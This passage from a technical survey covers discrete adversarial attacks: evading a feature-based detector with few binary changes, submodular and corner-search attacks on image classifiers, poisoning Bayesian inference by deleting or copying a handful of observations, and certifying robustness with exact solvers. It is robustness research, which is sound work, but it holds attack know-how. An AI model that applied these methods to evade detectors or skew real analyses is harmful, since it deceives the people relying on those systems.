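where σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.01, an entry contributes 0 at dᵢ = 0, 0.5 at dᵢ = 0.1 and 0.99 at dᵢ = 1. Unlike a true count, the formula has a useful gradient. After every step, the attack applies prioritized rounding and keeps the successful binary vector with the fewest changes so far.

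With no limit on the number of changes, σ-binary succeeded on 100%, 99.45%, 96.62% and 94.56% of the vectors for the four networks in the table, from top to bottom. With at most ten changes, the rates were 94.75%, 51.35%, 23.32% and 36.34%. In an earlier evaluation, 15 gradient-based attacks each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time against PAD-SMA. σ-binary itself succeeded on only 3.32% of vectors against PAD-SMA when its objective ignored the detector.

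### Searching by diminishing returns

An attacker can avoid rounding by changing whole entries one at a time. Let F(S) be the rise in loss when the attacker changes the entries in the set S. The marginal gain of another entry e is F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S). The function F is submodular if this gain never increases as S grows, a property also called diminishing returns.

For example, suppose the loss counts how many of eight hidden units are active. Feature a activates units 1 to 4, feature b activates units 5 to 8, and feature c activates units 1, 2, 5 and 6. Adding c first gains 4, but adding it after a gains only 2, because units 1 and 2 are already active. With a budget of two changes, adding a and b is optimal and gains 8.

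The greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the entry with the largest marginal gain. In this example, all three features tie at first. If the algorithm picks c, the next feature adds only 2, for a total of 6, which is 75% of the optimum.

Greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum if F is submodular, is 0 when S is empty and never falls when an entry joins S, and the only constraint is a limit of B changes. Let C be the best set of B entries. Adding all of C to the current set would bring F to at least F(C). By diminishing returns, this gain is at most B times the largest single marginal gain, so each greedy step closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap to F(C). After B steps, the fraction of the original gap that remains is at most (1 − 1/B)^B, which is always below 1/e. In the lecture slides *Submodular Maximization*, Naor attributes the result to Nemhauser, Wolsey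 and Fisher (1978) and notes that it is tight for coverage functions like the one above.

The guarantee for greedy search falls to one half if a matroid constraint, such as separate limits for separate groups of features, replaces the single limit. Buchbinder and Feldman (2024), in *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization subject to a Matroid*, improve on this, coming arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e without using randomness. The best previous deterministic guarantee was 0.5008.

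If adding an entry can lower the loss, the attacker also needs to be able to remove entries. Local search adds or removes one entry at a time for as long as this raises F. It then compares the final set S with the set of all entries outside S and keeps the better one. Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák (2009) proved that local search can achieve one third of the optimum for any non-negative submodular function when there is no budget. Dobzinski and Mor (2015) report in *A Deterministic Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* that a randomised algorithm from 2012 achieves one half, which is the best possible.

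These results require F to be non-negative. *Submodular Maximization by Simulated Annealing* (2010) explains that, without any restriction on F, it can take exponentially many evaluations just to tell whether the maximum is above zero. Adding a constant to F makes it non-negative but weakens the guarantee. For example, if the change in loss ranges from −10 to 5, adding 10 makes the maximum 15. A guarantee of one third of the maximum then ensures a value of only 5, which is a change in loss of −5, so the guarantee allows a perturbation that lowers the loss.

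Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) avoid negative gains by defining F differently in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. They let S be the set of words that the attacker may replace and F(S) the best result from replacing any of them. Adding a word to S never lowers F, because the attacker can leave that word unchanged. However, computing F(S) exactly may require trying every combination of replacements within S. They prove that F is submodular for two simplified types of text classifier, one of them a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number.

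### Restricting every pixel to plus or minus ε

Pixels also have two options if the attacker considers only the corners of the ℓ∞ cube. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, took this approach for an attacker who can query a network's loss but cannot see its gradient. They reasoned from the fact that FGSM solves an LP whose optimum lies at a corner. They also ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 images and found that most entries ended at −ε or ε.

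Moon and colleagues let S be the set of entries that move up by ε, while the rest move down by ε. An image with n entries then has 2ⁿ candidate perturbations. They call the problem NP-hard because of this number, but the proof is the reduction from maximum cut, which also uses entries of −1 and 1.

The attack is a local search with two changes that save queries. The first is lazy evaluation. Ordinary greedy search recalculates every marginal gain before each addition. The lazy version keeps the old gains in a sorted list, recalculates only the top one, and accepts that entry if it stays at the top. For a submodular function, this finds the entry with the highest gain, because gains never increase as entries are added. If gains can increase, the method may overlook the best entry.

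The second change is to perturb the pixels in each block together. For ImageNet, the search starts with 32 by 32 blocks on a 256 by 256 grid, which the attack enlarges to fit the image. With three colour channels, this gives 192 unknowns, compared with 268,203 entries in the full image. After each pass of additions and removals, the search splits every block into four and continues from the current solution. Most attacks succeeded before the blocks became very small.

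Moon and colleagues compared the method with NES and Bandits, two attacks that estimate the gradient from queries, and with PGD, which had the true gradient. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Test | Corner search | Bandits | NES | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, network trained to resist attacks | 48.0% (1,261) | 38.6% (1,877) | 29.5% (2,872) | 47.2% |
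| ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 98.5% (722) | 94.9% (1,030) | 80.3% (1,660) | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.01 | 81.3% (2,141) | 72.4% (2,318) | 48.2% (3,598) | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.05, chosen wrong label | 99.9% (7,485) | 92.3% (26,421) | 99.7% (16,284) | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the corner search slightly outperformed 20 steps of PGD, so restricting the search to corners cannot have weakened the attack much there. On ImageNet with ε = 0.01, it fell 18 percentage points short of PGD. The attack was limited to 10,000 queries in that test, so the shortfall could come from the limit, the restriction to corners or the search itself. The ImageNet budgets are not whole numbers of grey levels, so these results do not apply directly to 8-bit images.

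### When the gains grow

Moon and colleagues show that F need not be submodular even for logistic regression. For example, suppose two pixels both start at 0, with ε = 1 and the loss log(1 + e^(x₁ + x₂)). The loss is 0.13 when both pixels move down, 0.69 when one moves up and the other down, and 2.13 when both move up. Switching the first pixel from down to up adds 0.57 to the loss, and switching the second adds 1.43. Submodularity rules out such increasing returns.

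Greedy search still finds the optimum here, because moving each pixel up always helps. Replacing the loss with x₁ + x₂ would make both gains equal and F submodular, without changing the best perturbation. So whether F is submodular can depend on how the attacker measures damage, even when the difficulty of the problem stays the same.

They also prove a version of the one-third guarantee for functions that are nearly submodular. This version subtracts a penalty from the optimum. The penalty is the worst violation of submodularity for any pair of entries, multiplied by a factor that can grow with the square of the number of entries. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 entries, if the local search and the optimum each move a different half of the entries up, that factor is about 2.4 million. A violation of one millionth would then subtract about 2.4 from the optimum, so the bound is unlikely to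 be useful for a real network. The experimental evidence is stronger. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, greedy search reached about the same loss as PGD, and local search reached a slightly higher one.

A different measure, the submodularity ratio γ, gives a guarantee without a penalty that grows with the number of entries. γ is the smallest value, over every set S and every group of entries A outside it, of the sum of the entries' separate gains divided by their joint gain. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies an earlier theorem to attacks. If F never falls and the number of changes is limited, greedy search achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the optimum. In the logistic example, γ is (0.57 + 0.57)/2, or 0.57, and the guarantee is 43%. At γ = 0.1, it is less than 10%.

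The guarantee disappears when some entries raise the loss only in combination. Suppose four features are all absent, the attacker may add two, and the loss rises by 100 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ + x₄. Adding either of the first two features alone does not raise the loss, but adding both raises it by 100, so γ is 0. Greedy search adds the third and fourth features instead, which raises the loss by only 2.

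Greedy search has a stronger guarantee when the gains shrink only slightly. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) measures this shrinkage with the curvature α, which is 0 if the gains never shrink and 1 if they can shrink to nothing. For submodular functions, greedy search achieves at least (1 − e^(−α))/α of the optimum. This is 63% at α = 1 and 79% at α = 0.5, and it approaches 100% as α approaches 0, where greedy search becomes the top-B rule.

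Wang and colleagues proved lower bounds on γ that depend on how far a classifier's output can depart from its linearisation. They then attacked several versions of a recurrent network on two datasets, one of computer intrusions and one of medical records. Forcing all the parameters to be positive makes F submodular. When their gradient-guided greedy search tried the ten most promising changes at each step, this constraint reduced the average number of changes the search needed from 1.52 to 1.01 on the intrusion data and from 1.82 to 1.47 on the medical data. The constraint also reduced the network's accuracy on the intrusion data from 96% to 89%.

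The full greedy search, which had an hour per attack instead of a minute, needed an average of only one change in almost every test. When one change is enough, greedy search is exact for any function because it tries every possible single change. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well it works when several changes must be combined.

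## What happens when the integers count deleted and copied data points?

Unlike adding a feature to a file, which changes one input to a finished model, deleting or copying an observation changes the data used to estimate the model. The attacker therefore has to predict how the estimate will change. Carreau and colleagues study an attacker who chooses the number of times wᵢ that each observation i appears, with at most B deletions and extra copies in total (‖w − 1‖₁ ≤ B) and no wᵢ above L.

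### The posterior and the attacker's target

The victim is a statistician who wants to learn an unknown quantity θ, such as the effect of a loan on a firm's profit. The prior distribution describes how plausible each value of θ is before the data arrive, and the posterior distribution describes how plausible it is afterwards. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of each observation given θ. A doubled observation enters this product twice and a deleted one not at all, so the posterior is proportional to

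prior(θ) × exp(w₁f₁(θ) + … + wₙfₙ(θ)),

where fᵢ(θ) is the logarithm of the probability of observation i given θ.

Carreau and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the posterior is from the attacker's target distribution. This divergence is the average of log(target density / posterior density) over values of θ drawn from the target, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

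The derivative of this divergence with respect to wᵢ is the average of fᵢ under the current posterior minus its average under the target. If an observation fits the current posterior better than the target, the derivative is positive, and slightly lowering the observation's weight brings the posterior closer to the target. The attacker can estimate both averages from random samples of θ, even without a formula for either density. If the two distributions in the KL divergence were swapped, the gradient would also require the target's density.

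### Convex, but still hard over the integers

The second derivatives of the divergence are the covariances between fᵢ and fⱼ under the current posterior. Every covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, so the divergence is a convex function of the weights. Any local minimum is therefore global once the attacker drops the integer constraint. Attacks on neural networks lack this property because they maximise a loss that is generally not concave.

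The integer problem remains hard. Suppose the data are n numbers from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, the prior is also normal, and L is 1, so the attacker can only delete. The posterior then depends only on how many numbers remain and what they add up to. If the target is the posterior that would result from deleting m numbers with a sum of s, the divergence can reach zero only if some m of the numbers add up to s. Deciding whether such a subset exists is a version of the NP-hard subset-sum problem.

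Carreau and colleagues' main method solves the relaxation first. Each round draws samples from the current posterior and the target, estimates the gradient, takes a small step against it, and projects the weights back to the nearest point within the limits. If the samples are independent and the curvature stays above some positive number, the expected squared distance from the relaxed optimum after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/t. For most models, the samples come from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods, whose draws are correlated and only approximately correct. This sampling takes most of the running time. A faster variant uses the estimated covariances to minimise a quadratic approximation in each round.

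### Rounding without exceeding the budget

Suppose the relaxed weights are (2.6, 1.7, 0.3), with B = 3 and L = 3. They differ from 1 by (1.6, 0.7, 0.7), which uses the budget exactly. Rounding each weight to the nearest integer gives (3, 2, 0), with deviations of (2, 1, 1), one more change than the budget allows. Carreau and colleagues use a rule that respects the budget:

1. Round every deviation down. Here this gives (1, 0, 0) and leaves two units of the budget.
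2. Consider the deviations with a fractional part above ½. Round up the ones with the largest fractional parts until the budget runs out.

The fractional parts are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, so the rule rounds up the second and third deviations to give (1, 1, 1), which corresponds to weights of (2, 2, 0). Its squared distance from the relaxed solution is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.54, compared with 0.74 for the next-best choices, weights of (3, 2, 1) or (3, 1, 0).

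Carreau and colleagues prove that the rule always finds a nearest allowed integer point. Rounding up a deviation with fractional part f changes its squared error from f² to (1 − f)², a reduction of 2f − 1. Each rounding up uses one unit of the budget, so taking the largest reductions first is optimal, as in the top-B rule. Because 0 and L are integers, a weight between them stays within those limits when rounded to a neighbouring integer, so no separate check is needed.

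The nearest integer point may still be a poor attack. Suppose ten observations are identical and the relaxed optimum requires three extra copies in total. A gradient method that starts with equal weights gives each observation a weight of 1.3. Rounding returns every weight to 1, which cancels the attack, even though copying any three of the observations once would match the relaxed optimum.

### Using one gradient or many

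Carreau and colleagues also adapt FGSM to this problem. They estimate the gradient once, at the original data, and change the weights of the B observations with the largest gradient magnitudes by one unit each, against the sign of the gradient. When L = 2, every weight must be 0, 1 or 2, so deviations are −1, 0 or 1. The top-B rule applies in this case, and FGSM solves the linearised problem exactly if the gradient estimate is exact.

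For larger L, FGSM may not find the optimum even for the linearised problem. Suppose the gradient is (−5, 4, 1), B is 2 and L is 3. FGSM copies the first observation once and deletes the second, which lowers the linearised divergence by 9, but copying the first observation twice would lower it by 10. The exact solution takes the observations in decreasing order of gradient magnitude and changes each one's count by as many units as its limits allow, which is up to L − 1 if the observation is worth copying but only one if it is worth deleting.

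Coordinate descent in integer steps makes one deletion or copy at a time and re-estimates the gradient after each, much like bit coordinate ascent on binary features. The counts stay integers throughout, so the method needs no rounding. Its second-order version predicts that changing observation i by one unit will change the divergence by −|gᵢ| + ½Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the variance of fᵢ. Changing an observation with |gᵢ| = 2 and Hᵢᵢ = 1 would lower the predicted divergence by 1.5, but changing one with |gᵢ| = 3 and Hᵢᵢ = 8 would raise it by 1, despite the larger gradient. The method stops when every allowed change would raise the predicted divergence, even if some of the budget is left.

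### A bound on the cost of rounding

In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) keep the same weights and limits but let the attacker target a few posterior averages instead of a whole distribution. The objective is then the sum of squared differences between these averages and their targets. This is a special case of the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions through chosen features. The averages are nonlinear functions of the weights, so the objective is generally not convex, and the gradient search may stop at a point that is not the optimum of the relaxed problem.

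Let v be the relaxed point that the search reaches, z the integer point after rounding, F the objective and ξ an upper limit on the size of its curvature. Naveiro and colleagues show that

F(z) − F(v) ≤ ∇F(v)·(z − v) + (ξ/2)‖z − v‖₂².

In the example with three weights, the squared distance is 0.54, so the last term is 0.27ξ. If 100 weights lie halfway between integers, the squared distance is 25 and the last term grows to 12.5ξ.

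The inequality limits how much rounding can worsen the attack that the search found, but not how much worse the rounded attack is than the best integer attack, which may lie in a different part of the allowed set. If F is convex and v is the relaxed minimum, the same expression also limits this second gap. No integer attack can then have a value below F(v), so F(z) exceeds the integer optimum by at most F(z) − F(v). This argument uses only convexity and the curvature limit, so it also applies to the KL divergence when its curvature is bounded. In practice, ξ is unknown, and Naveiro and colleagues tune their step sizes by experiment instead.

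### Experiments on simulated and real data

Carreau and colleagues first simulated 100 observations from a straight line with a slope of 0.3. The attacker wanted to move the posterior mean of the slope to 0 while leaving the rest of the posterior unchanged, with L = 2 and between 5 and 55 changes. They repeated the experiment 30 times. The second-order methods did best, and FGSM did clearly worst. Above 30 changes, FGSM's divergence began to rise because it pushed the slope past zero, while the other methods' divergence reached about 0.1.

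Beyond 40 changes, the divergence also rose for the methods that round a relaxed solution, but not for second-order coordinate descent. The true optimum cannot get worse as the budget B grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller attack. Carreau and colleagues compared the solutions before and after rounding and concluded that rounding probably caused the rise. At larger budgets, fewer of the relaxed weights were already integers.

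Naveiro and colleagues ran a similar test with 200 observations and two correlated features, again with L = 2. Their attacker tried to move the first coefficient from about 2 to 0. With 100 changes, all the iterative methods came very close to the target, but the second coefficient also moved, from about −0.8 to 0.7. When the target covered the full posterior instead, the first coefficient fell only to about 0.5 and the second ended near −0.6. FGSM again levelled off early because it ranked the observations by their influence on the original posterior and never updated the ranking.

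Much smaller fractions of the data were enough in some of the real datasets:

| Data | Observations | Changes | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 404 | 30 | Coefficient for number of rooms falls from 3.2 to 0.8 |
| Microcredit trial in Mexico | 16,560 | 20 | Estimated effect on profit rises from −4.71 to 6.28 |
| Soil along the river Meuse | 152 | 20 deletions | Coefficient for frequent flooding falls from 0.42 to 0.05 |
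| Radon in Minnesota homes | 919 | 7 deletions | Expected health cost falls from 2,188 to 1,976 |

The first two rows come from Carreau and colleagues and the last two from Naveiro and colleagues. In the microcredit trial, the 95% credible interval, the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, included zero before the attack and ran from 0.02 to 12.43 after it. In the radon example, a regulator orders work on a new home if the expected health cost exceeds the work's cost of 2,000. The attacker deleted only data on homes in other counties, but this still changed the decision because the model shares information between counties. The experiment shows that seven deletions are enough, but not whether fewer would be.

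The two papers differ on which method is best. On the Meuse data, the methods that round a relaxed solution were close to the target after 20 deletions. Coordinate descent needed 30, and FGSM had not reached the target after 40. But Naveiro and colleagues ran coordinate descent without the second-order term that had helped in the earlier simulation. Rounding caused problems in their tests too, sometimes pushing the coefficient past the target with larger budgets.

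The worst case also depends on the target. Carreau and colleagues repeated the microcredit attack with a single deletion and a milder target. The data contain one extreme outlier whose removal would sharply raise the estimated effect, but the attack deleted a different observation and raised the estimate only to −3.67. Deleting the outlier would also have changed the estimated noise level, which the target kept fixed. With a much more extreme target for the effect, the attack deleted the outlier.

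### How few deletions can change a conclusion?

Many analysts care about one number, such as a regression coefficient, and want to know how few observations they would have to remove to flip its sign. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, credit this form of the question to Broderick, Giordano and Meager, who found in 2020 that removing less than 0.5% of the data could often overturn the conclusions of landmark economics studies. Their method scores each observation by a first-order estimate of how much removing it would move the coefficient, then removes those with the highest scores. Naveiro and colleagues point out that FGSM produces essentially the same ranking when the attacker can only delete observations and targets a single posterior average.

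The ranking can miss the worst subset because the scores don't account for how a deletion changes the influence of the remaining data. For example, a line through the origin fitted to the points (3, 4), (1, 5) and (1, −6) has a slope equal to the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², or 11/11 = 1. Removing point i lowers the slope by xᵢrᵢ/(11 − xᵢ²), where rᵢ is the signed vertical distance from the line to the point. The first-order estimate of this change is xᵢrᵢ/11.

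| Removed point | Estimated fall in slope | Actual fall | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.27 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 5) | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (1, −6) | −0.64 | −0.7 | 1.7 |

The ranking puts (1, 5) first. The two positive estimates add up to only 0.64, so the method predicts that no set of deletions can make the slope negative, but removing (3, 4) alone does. That point contributes 9 to the sum of x², which is 11, so its actual effect is 5.5 times the estimate.

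*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) uses the term "failure without re-run" for cases where dropping a small fraction of the data could change the conclusion but the approximation finds no such fraction. Refitting the model without the selected points can correct some of these failures. With two deletions, the ranking selects (1, 5) and (3, 4), and refitting gives a slope of −6. The analyst then knows that the conclusion is fragile, but not that a single deletion would have been enough to change it.

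Rubinstein and Hopkins give a larger example with a yes-or-no feature that is 1 for only about 1% of the observations. In the first version, removing any 158 observations leaves the sign of the main coefficient unchanged. They then slightly alter the feature for the other observations, which makes the sign extremely fragile. Once the 1% are removed, the feature is almost constant, so the regression depends heavily on tiny differences that hardly mattered before. Neither the ranking nor a greedy search by Kuschnig and colleagues detects the change in fragility.

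### Proving that no smaller set exists

Any set of deletions that flips the sign gives an upper bound on the minimum number needed. Rubinstein and Hopkins provide lower bounds. Their first algorithm, ACRE, splits the effect of removing k observations into the first-order estimate and a correction. It finds the exact maximum of the estimate by sorting the scores, then bounds the correction by a product of three factors, each of which it can bound without trying every subset. The bounds hold for any dataset, and ACRE runs in time of order n²d + n² log n for n observations and d features.

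ACRE gives weak bounds when the data contain categories, such as countries, because deleting every observation in one category leaves its coefficient undefined. A second algorithm, OHARE, first adjusts the data for the categories. It then divides the k deletions among the categories using a dynamic programme like the one for the knapsack problem.

They tested OHARE on 14 regressions from three economics studies. The table shows four of them. The ranking and greedy columns give how many deletions each method used to flip the sign.

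| Regression | Observations | Ranking | Greedy search | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of countries' growth figures | 3,895 | 136 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, smallest minimum | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, most deletions | 10,368 | 570 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon health insurance, one outcome | 23,361 | 257 | 257 | 77 |

In the second row the bounds are equal, so the minimum is exactly five deletions, which the ranking found. For the growth figures, the minimum is between 29 and 110, so the ranking overestimated it by at least 26. In the other two rows, the true minimum could be less than a third of the number either search found.

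In theory, ACRE's upper and lower bounds on the effect of k deletions nearly coincide when the features have no heavy tails, the labels follow a linear model with normal noise, there are many more observations than features, and k is not too large. Without such conditions on the data, computing matching bounds is intractable under standard complexity assumptions, according to earlier work by Moitra and Rohatgi that Rubinstein and Hopkins cite. Rubinstein and Hopkins certify only the effect of deletions on least-squares regression, and leave logistic regression and other kinds of change to the data for future work.

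## How far below the optimum do the approximations fall?

An approximate attack can fall short in three ways. It may replace the loss with its linearisation and so solve the wrong problem. It may search the true loss but stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a distant perturbation would do more damage. Or it may find a good fractional perturbation and then weaken it by rounding. Most methods have only one or two of these weaknesses:

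| Method | Linearising | Local optimum | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a whole-level budget | yes | no | no |
| PGD with whole-level steps, starting at x | no | yes | no |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, then rounding | no | yes | yes |
| Exact solver with continuous pixels, then rounding | no | no | yes |
| Exact solver with integer pixels, if it finishes | no | no | no |

Let R(d) = L(x + d) − L(x) be the rise in loss. Suppose a search stops at the continuous perturbation v, and rounding turns v into the integer perturbation z. If c is the best continuous perturbation and d* the best integer one, then R(d*) cannot exceed R(c), so

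R(d*) − R(z) ≤ [R(c) − R(v)] + [R(v) − R(z)].

The first bracket is the loss from the search and the second is the loss from rounding. Rounding changes nothing when the FGSM step is a whole number of pixel levels, but it can remove nearly all of the effect of a faint ℓ2 perturbation of a large image.

### What linearising can cost

Suppose the linear gain g·d = g₁d₁ + … + gₙdₙ differs from R(d) by at most (M/2)ε² for every allowed perturbation. The number M measures how strongly the loss curves. Let p be the exact solution of the linearised problem, such as the FGSM perturbation, and let d* be the true optimum. Three inequalities then limit the shortfall:

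1. R(d*) ≤ g·d* + (M/2)ε², by the assumption about the error.
2. g·d* ≤ g·p, because p has the largest linear gain.
3. g·p ≤ R(p) + (M/2)ε², by the same assumption.

Together they give R(d*) − R(p) ≤ Mε². If the loss is convex or concave on the allowed set, the linearisation error has only one sign and the bound falls to (M/2)ε².

The argument also holds when the entries must be integers, because it only compares allowed perturbations with each other. It does require p to be the best integer solution of the linearised problem, which the top-B rule finds when every change uses the same amount of the budget. If a method guarantees only half of the best linear gain, as simple rounding does for the knapsack problem, the bound increases by the other half.

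Halving an ℓ∞ budget halves the linear gain but divides the error bound by four, so linearising works best for small perturbations. This does not help an attacker who adds features to a program file, because the smallest possible change moves a feature across its whole range.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their gradient can jump where a unit switches on or off. If this happens just beyond x, the linearisation error can be proportional to ε. The bound still holds for any given ε, but M may have to grow as ε shrinks.

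### Why M can grow with the number of pixels

For a smooth loss under an ℓ∞ budget, M is at most the largest absolute value of v′Hv, where H is the table of second derivatives at any point in the allowed set and every entry of v is between −1 and 1. For n inputs, v′Hv has n² terms, so if all the second derivatives equal h, setting every entry of v to 1 gives M = n²h. For a 28-by-28-pixel image and h = 0.001, M is about 615, and with a budget of 0.1 the shortfall is at most about 6.1.

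The linear gain ε‖g‖₁ also grows with the number of pixels, roughly in proportion to n if the average gradient entry stays the same size. If each pixel interacts with a fixed number of others, M grows in proportion to n too, and the relative shortfall need not get worse. If every pixel interacts with every other, M can grow in proportion to n², in which case the bound eventually exceeds the linear gain and becomes useless.

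The loss function contributes little to M. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) proves that the curvature of the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, is at most ½ with respect to the network's scores. A large M must therefore come from the network, either because small changes to the pixels change the scores a lot or because the scores respond nonlinearly to the pixels.

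### A loss with two entries

Suppose the rise in loss is

R(d) = d₁ + 0.2d₂ − d₁d₂,

and each entry lies between −ε and ε. The gradient at d = 0 is (1, 0.2), so FGSM returns (ε, ε), which raises the loss by 1.2ε − ε². The loss is linear in each entry when the other is fixed, so some corner of the square is optimal. The only serious rival to FGSM's corner is (ε, −ε), which raises the loss by 0.8ε + ε². The error of the linearisation is at most ε², so M = 2.

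| ε | Rise at (ε, ε), the FGSM solution | Rise at (ε, −ε) | Shortfall of FGSM | Bound Mε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 2.00 |

FGSM is exact up to a budget of ε = 0.2, where the two corners give the same loss. Above that, the interaction between the entries outweighs the second entry's small gradient. At ε = 1, FGSM achieves a ninth of the optimum, while changing the first entry alone would raise the loss by 1.

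FGSM's result also falls from 0.35 to 0.20 when the budget doubles from 0.5 to 1. The true optimum cannot fall as the budget grows, so a drop like this is a sign of a poor attack, and detecting it doesn't require an exact solver.

PGD does better here because it recomputes the gradient. Starting at zero with steps of 0.1 and a budget of 1, it first raises both d₁ and d₂. Once d₁ exceeds 0.2, the derivative for d₂ turns negative and d₂ starts to fall. PGD reaches the optimal corner (1, −1) after 15 steps.

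### The first-order gap

To judge whether a search has finished, we can linearise the loss again at the point where it stopped. Let v be the perturbation found and h the gradient of the loss at x + v. The first-order gap is the largest value of h·(d − v) over all allowed d. It measures how much further the loss could rise if it were linear from that point on. Under an ℓ∞ budget, and ignoring the valid range, it equals

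ε‖h‖₁ − h·v.

In the two-entry example with ε = 1, the gradient at FGSM's solution (1, 1) is (0, −0.8). The gap is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the attack can still be improved. At the optimum (1, −1), the gradient is (2, −0.8) and the gap is 2.8 − 2.8 = 0.

If the loss were concave, it would never rise above its linearisation, so the gap would be an upper bound on the shortfall. For other losses, a gap of zero shows only that no move within the budget raises the loss to first order. For example, with a budget of 1.5, the corner (−1.5, 1.5) raises the loss by 1.05. The gap there is zero because the gradient, (−0.5, 1.7), has the same signs as the corner. But the opposite corner, (1.5, −1.5), raises the loss by 3.45.

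PGD with very small steps ends at the worse corner from about 27% of random starting points. The chance that ten independent restarts all end there is about two in a million. Restarts are much less reliable when only a tiny fraction of starting points lead to the optimum.

The first-order gap cannot confirm that a perturbation is optimal when its entries must be integers. If each entry in this example must be −1, 0 or 1, the best perturbation is (1, −1), with a rise of 1.8. Its gap within the continuous budget of 1.5 is still 1.4, because fractional values would produce a larger rise.

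The same case shows how losses from searching and rounding combine. If PGD stops at (−1.5, 1.5), the rise is 1.05, which is 2.40 below the continuous optimum of 3.45. Rounding towards zero gives (−1, 1) and reduces the rise by another 0.85, to 0.2. The total shortfall is 3.25, but 1.65 of this comes from the integer constraint and would remain even with an exact solver. The rounded result is therefore 1.6 below the best integer perturbation.

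Liang and colleagues build similar checks into an attack based on a general-purpose optimisation solver. For each solution, the attack reports how far the constraints are violated and estimates how close the solution is to a stationary point, where no small allowed move improves the loss to first order. In their tests, the search stopped once both numbers fell below 0.01. If it reaches its iteration limit first, the user can see that the solution needs more work. PGD normally stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it has converged. Even a stationary point can be a poor local optimum, and only an exact solver or a tight upper bound can rule that out.

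### An attack that PGD missed

The main comparisons between gradient attacks and exact solvers date from 2017 to 2019 and use small image classifiers, so their figures are now mostly of historical interest. None of the comparisons below required pixel values to be integers, and any integer variables in the solvers represented ReLU states. The measured shortfalls therefore come from the search alone and exclude any loss from rounding pixel values.

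In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked an MNIST image of an 8 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified every result as an 8. A MILP solver found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify the image as a 2.

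To see why PGD had failed, they plotted the loss on a plane through the original image, PGD's best result and the solver's result. In that plane, the successful perturbations occupied only a corner of the allowed region. If the steps stay too large, the search can bounce between the region's edges without ever landing in such a corner, so the step size has to shrink during the search. Gradients over much of the region also pointed away from the true worst case, which smaller steps alone would not correct.

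The budget of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels, so an attacker who had to supply an 8-bit image could change each pixel by at most 25. The successful region was a small corner, so losing half a level might exclude all of it. The example proves that PGD missed a continuous attack, but it does not show whether an 8-bit attack exists.

Gowal and colleagues also measured how often PGD might fail across whole test sets. The networks in the table were trained to be easy to verify. The last column gives the difference between the two error rates as a number of images out of 10,000.

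| Data | ε | Error caused by PGD | Proven upper limit on the error | Images in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.11% | 2.23% | 12 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 3.90% | 4.48% | 58 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 6.12% | 8.05% | 193 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% | 454 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 45.09% | 49.98% | 489 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 65.23% | 67.96% | 273 |

The last column is an upper limit on the number of attacks that PGD missed. Gowal and colleagues gave the solver ten minutes per image, then tried to prove robustness with an LP relaxation, and counted the image as vulnerable if both failed. On MNIST, this limit rises steeply with the budget, either because PGD misses more attacks or because the solver leaves more images undecided.

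For networks without any defence, an exact attack can raise the error rate only slightly above what approximate attacks achieve. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, PGD fooled the undefended network on every image, so an exact attack could not have raised the error rate, though it could still have found a higher loss or a smaller perturbation.

### Exact error rates from mixed-integer programming

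Gowal and colleagues took their MILP formulation from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017). For one MNIST classifier and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proved that none existed for the rest, so 4.38% is the exact worst-case error rate. They report that their solver found more adversarial examples than a strong first-order attack for every training method and architecture they considered, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

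Much of the solver's speed came from bounding each ReLU's input tightly before the search began, so that fewer units needed a binary variable. A fast method computed the bounds first, and a slower, tighter one was used only where it could still help. In one test, the solver took 3.5 seconds per image on average and settled at least half of the images without branching. The average rose to 58 seconds when the bounds covered all valid images instead of only those within the perturbation budget.

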